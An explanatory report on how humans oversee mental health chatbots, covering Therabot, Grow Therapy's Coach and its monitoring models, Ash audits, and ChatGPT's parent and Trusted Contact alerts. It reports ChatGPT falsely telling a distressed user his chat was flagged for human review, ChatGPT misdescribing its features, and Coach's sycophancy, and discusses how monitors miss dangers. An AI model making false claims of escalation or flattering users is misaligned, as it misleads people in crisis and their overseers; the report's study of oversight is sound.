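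But these programs follow a fixed protocol. Their developers can read every exercise before release, and a patient in the trial receives the same material as a patient two years later. Heinz told Dartmouth that with a generative chatbot, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." Kabrel and colleagues therefore want such chatbots used, for now, only within care that a clinician manages. Under their proposal, a therapist might, for example, read a summary before each session instead of every message, as long as a person remains responsible for the patient and the software makes no important clinical decision alone.

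The difference between fixed and generative programs is a good reason to demand more evidence before withdrawing supervision from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that supervision must be permanent. That evidence is hard to gather because the worst harms are rare. By the same arithmetic as in the AMIE study, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 users without a serious incident to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Developers also replace their models. The version of Therabot in the trial was based on Falcon-7B and Llama 2, which are now several years old. A newer model might be safer, but Heinz and colleagues would not have tested it.

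If software chose which messages staff read, it could also miss one of the two types of problem that Therabot's staff dealt with. A crisis classifier detects signs that the user is in danger. It might have flagged most of the conversations behind the 15 safety contacts, but it isn't designed to flag a calm exchange in which the chatbot gives bad medical advice, as happened in some of the 13 corrections. To test the software without leaving users unprotected, a team could keep reading every message for a while before reducing supervision, and count how many of the problems it found the software would have missed.

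*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small trial that relied on alerts. Software flagged 8% of participants, staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of the flagged participants met the criteria for contacting them. The trial doesn't show whether the software missed anyone who needed help. Kabrel and colleagues add that reviewing alerts often falls to care coordinators, who are already overworked and badly paid in many health systems, so a service could reduce its clinicians' workload but create a new bottleneck.

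Therabot's developers have not yet dropped human supervision. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported in August that the chatbot was still available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz couldn't say whether or when it would reach the market. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) mentions several more trials and repeats the warning that such chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis without oversight by clinicians. It also says that Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to bring Therabot to patients. This gives them a financial interest in the results, which makes independent trials more important.

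Another company has begun offering AI therapy under lighter supervision. In August 2026, Limbic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had chosen it for a pilot programme involving older and disabled Americans on Medicare. Its service, Unpacked, provides therapy for depression and anxiety through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. Limbic will collect data on safety and outcomes for the regulator. Like the Therabot trial, the pilot will study AI therapy with clinician supervision, so it can't directly show what would happen without it.

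## Grow Therapy: clinicians review selected conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 therapists, uses software to choose which of its chatbot's conversations a clinician reads. The chatbot, Coach, helps adult clients reflect and practise skills between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues describe how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over ten months in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026). They argue that having clinicians read everything, as Therabot's staff did, is unworkable at scale and may make a service less safe, because people who watch for rare errors soon stop noticing them.

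The research on attention supports the second half of that argument, while the first half depends on when clinicians read the conversations. They can't approve every reply in advance without making the chatbot useless late at night, but reading conversations afterwards is more feasible. At five minutes each, all 352,649 would take about 29,400 hours, or roughly 18 full-time reviewers over the ten months. Five minutes may even be an overestimate. Grow Therapy (2026) had counted more than 800,000 messages when it announced Coach's launch in April, and *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 80,000 clients in the first five months. That is about ten messages per client, compared with 260 for Therabot's users. Full review would be expensive and tiring, but a company of this size could probably do it, so the case for selective review depends mainly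 on whether it finds the conversations that matter.

### Three layers

The first layer is design and testing. Psychologists wrote the instructions that define Coach's role and forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. They also wrote test conversations with simulated clients. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. A separate language model scores Coach's performance, and staff compare a sample of its scores with human ratings. Company staff and an outside security firm also try to trick Coach into breaking its rules.

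The second layer works during the conversation. Each time the client sends a message, one language model writes a reply while another checks the message for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. The client receives the reply only if the second model finds no serious concern. In Baum and Laux's terms, this software is a gate that operates without a human.

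The safety model checks only what the client writes. The third layer checks Coach's answers. In it, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness, and psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations. They give priority to those with safety alerts and read a larger share of those that are unusually long or have low scores. They also read a random sample of conversations that raised no flag. Engineers use the reviewers' findings to change Coach's instructions, the threshold for an alert or the scoring.

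### From a message to the therapist's decision

Suppose the bereaved woman from the opening section has a Grow therapist, and tells Coach at two on a Saturday morning that she cannot see the point of going on. If the safety model rates this as a lower-level concern, Coach asks whether she is safe and suggests sources of support. If it detects active suicidal thinking, the conversation stops and her screen shows the 988 helpline and other crisis resources. Coach then stays off until her therapist turns it back on. According to *Coach*, Grow Therapy's help page for therapists, an alert appears in the therapist's dashboard, where the therapist can review the concern.

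The therapist decides what to do next. Grow Therapy's *Clinical Risk Consultation Request* describes an alert as an opportunity to follow up with the client directly. The therapist might assess the client with a standard suicide risk questionnaire, write or update a safety plan, and consider whether the client needs more intensive care. Only the therapist can then decide whether to restore the client's access to Coach.

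A therapist who knows the woman can interpret her message better than a stranger could. But Coach stops talking and nobody takes over straight away, whereas Therabot kept talking to users in danger while staff tried to reach them. There is good reason not to let a coaching tool handle a crisis, but the pause leaves her with less support than before unless she contacts a helpline or her therapist sees the alert.

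### When the therapist is asleep or away

A therapist probably won't immediately see an alert that arrives at two on a Saturday morning. Nobody at Grow watches conversations live, and the company's guidance sets no deadline for responding to an alert. For ordinary messages, Grow Therapy's *Contact your provider in the mobile app* tells clients to expect an answer within one to three business days.

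Grow has clinicians who advise therapists on risky cases, but they usually take one or two business days to reply and do not handle emergencies. According to the request form, the service is closed from 23 December to 5 January. The therapists are independent contractors who, under the form's terms, "retain full responsibility" for clinical decisions. The guidance does not mention a colleague who receives the alert when a therapist is on holiday. Until her therapist logs in, the woman may have only the crisis resources on her screen. New York and California require roughly the same of companies that employ no clinicians.

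Grow Therapy's *Use Coach in the iOS mobile app* warns clients that Coach is not a crisis tool and that nobody monitors it in real time. The warning may lead some people to call a helpline first, but the safety model exists because others will still tell Coach about a crisis.

The chief executive of Talkspace, another therapy company, said in Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* that therapists oversee its chatbot and can direct someone to an emergency room or send the police to check on them. A police visit can do harm, and Grow asks therapists in its guidance to consider the breach of confidentiality and what such a visit means in some communities. A milder solution would be to pass any alert that a therapist has not opened within an hour to an on-call clinician. This would cost money, and the clinician wouldn't know the client, but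 nobody would have to read ordinary conversations.

By default, a therapist can read all of a client's conversations with Coach, but clients can choose a private mode in which the therapist sees only messages that the software flags as a potential safety concern. Private mode may help people say things they aren't ready to tell their therapist. However, if the safety model misses a sign of danger, the therapist, who knows the client and might have recognised it, won't see the conversation.

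### What the reviewers found and changed

Grow's reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services they didn't need. The team adjusted the threshold, and Scult and colleagues report that needless interruptions fell and the system still detected real concerns as well as before. They give no figures for either claim.

The reviewers also found that Coach was sycophantic when clients described conflicts with other people. It accepted and reinforced the client's account when it should have helped the client think about their own part in the dispute. The team traced this partly to Coach's memory. As a conversation went on, Coach had more of the client's version of events to draw on and increasingly sided with the client. Engineers reduced how much of the earlier conversation Coach could use, and its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

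These are the most convincing results in the paper, because two clinical judgements led to changes for every client. But the fix for sycophancy may create a risk that the paper doesn't discuss. A chatbot that retains less of a conversation might lose something a client said earlier that would make a later remark alarming.

Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software flagged as in those it didn't, so its scoring is better than choosing at random. Scult and colleagues also say the scoring captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that proportion depends on how many conversations the software flagged, which they don't report.

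For example, suppose the software flagged 10% of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers would judge 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others to be poor. The flagged group would contain 2,000 poor conversations and the unflagged group 4,500, so more than two-thirds of the poor conversations would be in the group that reviewers seldom read. With this fourfold difference in rates, the software would have to flag a fifth of all conversations, or about 70,000 at Grow, for the flagged group to contain half of the poor ones. The paper also doesn't say whether reviewers could see the software's score before giving their own. If they could, automation bias may have increased the agreement between reviewers and the software.

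### The missing numbers

Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations clinicians read, how many alerts the safety model raised, how many emergencies it missed, whether any client came to harm, or how long therapists took to respond. A health system's records could supply much of this. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations whose staff review selected conversations track missed and delayed escalations, safety events and the follow-up work left for people. It also suggests measuring the time to correction for systems that act on predictions.

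The paper reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations. This figure was produced by software and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Coach improved anyone's health. It is also a poor measure of how the few clients in danger fared, because they could do badly without noticeably changing it.

In its launch announcement, Grow Therapy claimed the safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations". The announcement doesn't say how many conversations this covers or how reviewers chose them. If most were conversations the safety model had already flagged, a high figure would be unsurprising, because the concerns it missed would mostly be in conversations it hadn't flagged.

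Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. These ties let them describe the system in more detail than outsiders could have, but also give them an interest in showing that selective review works. Nobody outside the company can check the results without the missing numbers. In June, Grow Therapy (2026) announced a partnership on safety standards with Stanford University, where the last two authors work, so a fully independent audit would have to come from outside both institutions.

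### Auditing the conversations nobody flagged

To estimate how many emergencies the safety model misses, an auditor has to check conversations that did not trigger an alert. She would first define a missed case, for example as a conversation in which the client expressed active suicidal thoughts and the safety model did not intervene. She would then give a random sample of all conversations without an alert, including private ones, to clinicians who didn't know what the software had decided. She would mix in some conversations with alerts so that the clinicians didn't assume everything they read was safe.

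Even if the clinicians read 3,000 conversations and find no missed case, there may be some among the conversations they didn't read. If the true rate of missed cases is *p*, the chance of finding none among *n* randomly chosen conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n* (the rule of three). For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a service with 350,000 conversations could still have up to about 350 missed cases.

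| Conversations read with no missed case | 95% upper bound | Possible missed cases in 350,000 | Reading time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,500 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 350 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 2,500 hours |

Lowering the upper bound tenfold requires reading ten times as many conversations. If there were 35 missed cases in 350,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 74% of the time. Ruling out harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require reading nearly all 350,000. Finding even one missed case among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 550. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every missed case they read. If they recognise only 80%, the upper bound after finding none in 3,000 would be about 440.

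The auditor would need to draw her sample often because Grow Therapy generally deletes clients' conversations with Coach 60 days after their care ends, according to its privacy guidance. A yearly audit would miss many clients who had left, some of whom may have left because something had gone badly wrong.

Slingshot AI has published a similar audit of its mental health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work for the company, examined 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read 600 of these, chosen at random, without seeing the software's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that Ash failed to offer resources when they were needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

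Only 1% of the conversations involved any such risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations could mean that Ash fails half of the people who need help. The six successes lower that figure a little, but Ash could still be missing nearly 40% of risky conversations. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample of this size can't detect rare failures. They also studied only users who had agreed to share their data, and these users may differ from the rest.

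### Planted test cases

An auditor can get a better estimate by writing conversations that contain a known danger and checking whether the system responds. If it detects all 300 planted emergencies, the upper bound on its failure rate for such emergencies is 1%. If real conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm were as common as they are on Ash, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 300 of them.

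Researchers already test chatbots with simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten, who varied across four levels of suicide risk and in how openly they discussed it. Six clinicians and a language model used the same questions to rate 90 of their conversations with general-purpose chatbots. In a larger test, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* ran 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots.

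Planted cases can only test for dangers that their writers thought of, though. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which a test writer would be unlikely to imagine. The test conversations were also short, stopping after 20 turns in the first study and ten in the second, while the sycophancy that Grow's reviewers found built up over many turns. An auditor therefore also needs random samples of real conversations, partly to learn what to put in the next set of tests.

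Most such tests examine only the software. To test Grow's whole arrangement, an auditor could create fictional clients for therapists who had agreed to take part, and have some of these clients send an alarming message on a Friday night. This would measure how long an alert goes unanswered, which nobody can learn by reading conversations. The auditor would have to reveal the test before a therapist called the police.

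### False alarms and bad replies

Software that selects conversations for review can also raise false alarms. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, the trial in which software flagged 8% of participants, none of the ten alerts met the threshold for a phone call. Five were for possible self-harm, but none of those participants had expressed suicidal thoughts. They had been talking about things such as panic attacks, the death of people they loved or feeling like a burden.

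The researchers had set the software to be highly sensitive, and it had few real emergencies to find because they had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts. With only ten alerts, the true share that warrant a call could be as high as 26%, so the result doesn't show that such alerts are always false.

A false alarm has worse consequences at Grow than it did in the trial, where a clinician had to read a transcript. At Grow, the client also loses access to Coach until her therapist restores it, and she might learn not to mention panic or death again. If 8% of Grow's first 80,000 clients had triggered an alert, therapists would have received about 6,400 alerts. The real number could be higher or lower, since Grow's clients are all in therapy and its safety model has different settings.

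Monitoring software also has to detect when the chatbot behaves badly, and it may be worse at this. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a monitoring tool called ASTRA on 100 conversations written by clinicians. ASTRA checks a whole conversation for eight kinds of risk, four in the user's behaviour and four in the chatbot's. It detected every conversation in which a user indicated thoughts of self-harm, even subtly, and raised no false alarms for this risk. But it detected only 74% of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts (95% confidence interval 54% to 90%), and 68% of those in which the chatbot was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate.

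Szoke and colleagues warn that ASTRA isn't ready for use with real patients, and Grow's software may perform differently. Still, the pattern suggests that clinicians should spend more of their reading time on Coach's own replies, since a human reviewer may see a bad one only if it gets a low quality score or is picked at random.

### Whether one model can check another

A serious objection to all of this monitoring is that the chatbot and the model that checks it may miss the same emergencies. If each misses one emergency in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But if they fail on the same messages, the second model adds nothing. Language models learn from similar text, so their failures are probably related to some extent.

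Scult and colleagues call their safety model independent, but they don't name it or say how it differs from the model behind Coach. Grow Therapy lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the suppliers of its AI features. Using different suppliers for the two models might help, although both models could still misunderstand the same slang or hint.

The Ash audit contains the best evidence that two models that work differently can each catch risks the other misses. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources. In one, the user with the private code later mentioned only the shapes and colours. The classifier did not flag this, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered help.

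However, clinicians found those 80 conversations because a third model had flagged them. If all three models had missed the same danger, clinicians could have found it only in the 600 conversations they read at random. High agreement between models doesn't rule this out, because models that miss the same dangers also agree.

Monitoring software can also fail where a human reader would not, because content filters can block the material it has to assess. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports that a filter cut short a language model's answers when it was asked to score simulated mental health conversations, and the researchers had to connect to the model by another route. Szoke and colleagues replaced their cloud service's standard filter so that ASTRA could process descriptions of suicide and self-harm. A company that overlooked this problem could have a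 monitor that works well on ordinary conversations but fails on the most dangerous ones.

Grow's random sample of unflagged conversations is its main protection against dangers that all of its software misses. The paper describes the sample only as a baseline for calibration and does not give its size. If clinicians read 300 of these conversations over the ten months, they could easily have found nothing while thousands of missed cases remained. Reading 30,000 would have given Grow strong evidence about its safety, but it has not published any such evidence.

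## ChatGPT's self-harm alerts: software flags, people decide

At Grow Therapy, an alert goes to a therapist who already knows the client. ChatGPT's users have no assigned therapist, so OpenAI sends its alerts to someone in the user's life. For teenagers this is a parent with a linked account, and for adults it is one person they chose in advance. Both systems combine selective review with sign-off, because software flags a conversation and a trained reviewer then decides whether to send the alert.

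### Alerts to parents

The alerts to parents began on 29 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the other has to accept it. If software then detects possible self-harm, "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversation and receive only what OpenAI thinks they need to keep the teenager safe.

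OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alarm a parent when there was no real danger, and argued that this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

OpenAI's current help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, shows how the protection can lapse. Alerts are on by default, but a teenager can link to only one parent and can unlink at any time, although OpenAI tells the parent. The alerts also stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. If it mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, it notifies her and her parent, but she has to verify her age to correct the error. Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager over violent conversations.

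### Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the system for adults on 7 May. Users name one adult in their settings, and that person must accept within a week.

If the bereaved woman from the opening section enrolled before her husband died, she may well have chosen him as her contact. An account can have only one contact, so unless she has replaced him, any alert will go to his phone.

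If she chose her sister as her trusted contact, the software still has to flag her message at two in the morning, and "I can't see the point of going on" may be too ambiguous. If the software flags it, ChatGPT suggests ways to start a conversation with her sister and tells her that OpenAI may notify her sister. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human reviewers for this purpose only after the user has received this notice. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers think she may be in serious danger, OpenAI sends her sister a short message that suicide came up in a worrying way, with a request to check on her but no details of the chat.

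The reviewer's approval protects the sister from needless alarms, but the reviewer can't help if the software misses the message. The one-hour target covers only the review, and the sister may be asleep when the alert arrives. When she reads it, she won't know whether the woman described a plan. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service and that a contact may not always be available.

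| | Alerts to parents | Trusted Contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Teenagers with a linked parent | Adults who have named a contact |
| Default | On once the accounts are linked | Off until the user enrols and the contact accepts |
| What reviewers look for | Signs of acute distress | A serious safety concern about suicide |
| Notice to the user before review | None described | Required |
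| Target for review time | None given | Under one hour |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern and where to find help | That suicide came up, and how to offer support |

The May announcement referred to self-harm in general, but the help page now refers only to suicide. If the trigger has changed along with the wording, someone who injures herself without wanting to die may no longer set off an alert.

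### Adults without a contact

If the woman has not enrolled in Trusted Contact, OpenAI has nobody to notify. ChatGPT should still suggest a crisis helpline and encourage her to talk to someone she trusts, but the feature won't bring in a human reviewer.

Users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer set up a new account in September, four months after the feature launched, and ChatGPT never mentioned it. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. A spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest enrolling when a user types about suicidal thoughts, and that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. The spokesperson described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

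A crisis is also the hardest time to enroll. The contact must first accept an invitation, and someone considering suicide may not want to send one. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. She doubts that a chatbot can overcome this belief, and notes that a trained clinician would help a patient choose a contact.

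Others see more promise in the idea. In focus groups, members of Ursula Whiteside's suicide prevention charity, who have lived with suicidal thoughts, asked for a contact they could set up while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do that by asking about it when people create an account, so that even those who skip the question would have seen it.

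### How many reviewers it would take

OpenAI doesn't reveal the size of its review team, so the following figures are only an illustration. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and NPR was still relying on that month's data in September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people. Spending ten minutes on each person's conversations would take 225,000 hours a week, the work of 7,500 people each reviewing for 30 hours. With 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI would need 10,000 reviewers for 1.8 million people.

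Those totals assume that the software finds every true case and raises no false alarms. The table drops that assumption and uses invented accuracy settings for 900 million users. Its last two rows also use an invented enrollment rate of 1%.

| Who is covered | True cases detected | False-alarm rate | Flags per week | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed | True cases that reach a reviewer |
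| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 90% | 1% | 10.2 million | 12% | about 57,000 | 1,215,000 |
| Everyone | 90% | 0.1% | 2.1 million | 57% | about 11,700 | 1,215,000 |
| 1% of users | 90% | 0.1% | about 21,000 | 57% | about 117 | 12,150 |
| 1% of users, high threshold | 30% | 0.01% | about 4,900 | 82% | about 28 | 4,050 |

Enrolment and a high threshold together make the work manageable for a small team. But in the last row, the team sees only 0.3% of the 1.35 million people who show explicit signs. Most of the others have not enrolled. Another 9,450 have enrolled but don't reach the threshold, and people who only hint at what they intend are probably overrepresented among them. The real numbers could be higher or lower. For example, if people with a history of suicidal thoughts are more likely to enrol, as Whiteside's focus groups suggest, reviewers would receive more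 flags and a larger share of them would be correct.

To meet the one-hour target in the last row, OpenAI would need about five reviewers on duty day and night, and more at busy times.

Suppose that in the third row reviewers approve 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. Their review raises the share of alerts that are correct from 57% to 92%, but no alert is sent for 2,430 people whom the software correctly flagged. Reviewers can only reduce the number of true cases that lead to an alert, so to reach more people in danger, OpenAI has to change the software or the enrolment.

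Better software would greatly reduce the number of alerts people have to review. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express (2026). A similar improvement in detecting suicidal intent would roughly halve the reviewers' work, although intent is much harder to define than the content of an image.

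A correct flag does not mean that the user will die by suicide. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fears as many as 1,500 people a week may discuss suicide with ChatGPT and then take their own lives. NPR estimates that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm, so Altman's figure would be fewer than one in 600 of them. Reviewers have to decide whether to send an alert without knowing which users will take their own lives.

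### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT's replies, but not on how often its alerts are wrong or how many people in danger they miss. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Software scored the replies. The tests were deliberately hard, so the 9% failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use. More importantly, the scores don't measure the alerts, because ChatGPT can reply well to someone the alert system fails to flag.

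The same research suggests that the reviewers' task may be difficult. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a user is in danger is a different question, but it also depends on judgement. OpenAI could measure how consistent its reviewers are by having two of them assess some of the same conversations separately. This would cover only flagged conversations, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged ones, as Grow's reviewers do.

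### When ChatGPT invented a human review

In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally. When he asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that the chatbot had also raised one manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

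ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't send a conversation for human review or see whether another system has flagged it. A false promise like this is dangerous because someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another user in distress, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with the police.

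Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He replied that he was reporting harm and asked for escalation to a safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He sent more evidence and again got no sign that anyone had engaged with it. Adler sympathises with the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often lack the training to help people in crisis. But staff who lack the training or authority to act on the messages they answer provide very little oversight.

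Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This doesn't show whether OpenAI was running those tools on his conversations in May 2025, but the company seems to have had software that could have brought in a reviewer.

Trusted Contact might not help someone in Brooks's position today, because talk of suicide triggers it and his problem was delusion. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 out of 900 million. A reviewer would also struggle with a case like his, because reading a million words at 250 words a minute takes about 67 hours. She would have to rely on software to select the passages that matter.

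Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. NPR's test suggests that OpenAI had not fully fixed this problem by September 2026. ChatGPT had earlier told Brooks about a review that didn't exist, and in the test it told NPR's producer that it could see no such feature, although by then there was one.

### Privacy and fear of an alert

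In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, "to respect people's privacy". Trusted Contact is a compromise in which adults choose to enrol, they get a notice before anyone reviews the conversation, and their contact never sees what they wrote.

These protections could also deter people from asking for help. After one notice, a user may learn which words to avoid. Someone who values ChatGPT because it doesn't react like a worried relative may never enrol. OpenAI has published no evidence on how often either happens. It could compare what people disclose before and after they enrol, but a fall in explicit statements might mean they were hiding their thoughts or feeling better.

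OpenAI's other uses of human readers make the promise of privacy less convincing. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve the company's models. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors for this. They rate alternative replies on a scale of one to seven, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The setting that allows conversations to be used this way is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI removes names and contact details with a filter, which it admits can miss identifying information. Some users whose conversations were read had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

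A contractor in this programme could therefore read the bereaved woman's message and rate the reply, but couldn't contact her, because contractors don't see usernames. She would have lost some privacy without being any better protected. This is a good reason to tell users plainly who may read their conversations and why. OpenAI's notice does so only for Trusted Contact.

Users' conversations may also be exposed in court, whether or not OpenAI's reviewers read them. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports Altman's July 2025 statement that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over a user's most sensitive conversations. He called this "very screwed up".

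### Unsafe homes and consent

An alert can put a teenager in more danger if a parent is causing her distress. The alert leaves out the transcript, so a violent father won't learn that she wrote about him, but he will learn that she may be suicidal and has been confiding in ChatGPT. If she unlinks her account beforehand, he will find out about that too. OpenAI promises to share only what is needed for her safety, and argues that alerting a parent is better than doing nothing. That is probably right for most families. But a reviewer who has just read about abuse should be able to withhold the alert or pass the case to a child-protection specialist, and OpenAI has described no procedure for doing so.

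Adults have more choice, but a controlling partner could insist on being the contact. The user can remove her partner at any time, but OpenAI then sends him a brief notification, which may deter her. OpenAI could let users remove a contact silently. Some contacts would then wrongly believe they would still be alerted, but this seems a smaller risk than exposing a victim of abuse.

A friend who agrees to be a trusted contact may later find the responsibility too heavy. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, but someone who has received an alert may still feel responsible. To withdraw, the contact has to write to OpenAI's support team, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that this may take up to a week.

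Consent also limits whom the system can reach. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts can refuse to link her account. OpenAI could make alerts compulsory for everyone under 18, but it would first need to know who their parents are, and many teenagers might switch to another chatbot. Compulsory alerts for adults would be much harder to justify. Many adult users were already angry about restrictions in September 2025, as is clear from the title of *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*.

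### The people who review

OpenAI says its reviewers are specially trained, but it doesn't disclose their qualifications, pay or hours, whether they are employees or contractors, or how many conversations they read in a shift. The work is likely to be distressing, because reviewers read about suicide all day, have an hour to decide, and usually don't learn what happened to the person. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they get the workload limits and rest that the EDPS checklist recommends.

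The known facts about working conditions concern people who do other jobs for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that outsourced workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text to help make ChatGPT safer earned less than $2 an hour. One reviewer on Project Lily, who lives in North America, earned more than $50 an hour through the recruitment company Mercor, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Pay can vary this much between workers for the same company, so neither figure is a guide to what the self-harm team earns.

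Reviewers' pay and hours also affect users. A tired reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may dismiss a real one, and a strict time limit adds pressure to decide after reading only a few lines. Without revealing anything about a user, OpenAI could publish how many reviewers work each shift, how long a review usually takes and what share of flags reviewers reject.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments are suing OpenAI over deaths and other harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. In several of the suits, the plaintiffs allege that human oversight was missing when it could have mattered. The courts have not yet decided these claims.

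One suit concerns Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, says the suit alleges that "There was no human review system, and no one came to help Joshua." In its own account from that month, OpenAI described human review of threats to other people but only helplines and supportive replies for users at risk of suicide, which lends the allegation some support. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents a month later and Trusted Contact the following May. This does not establish whether an alert would have saved him.

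Enneking's suit is one of seven filed in California in November 2025. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*, published by a law firm for the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI was technically able to flag dangerous conversations for human review and chose not to. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become in 2025, which would suggest poor monitoring rather than a deliberate choice, the more serious accusation. Internal records of what the software flagged, and who saw it, could show which account is correct.

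The plaintiffs want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact immediately after a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Trusted Contact does send alerts, but only for people who enrol and only after a review. Skipping the review would save up to an hour or so but send contacts many more false alarms. Ending the conversation is riskier because it could itself do harm, as Therabot's developers feared.

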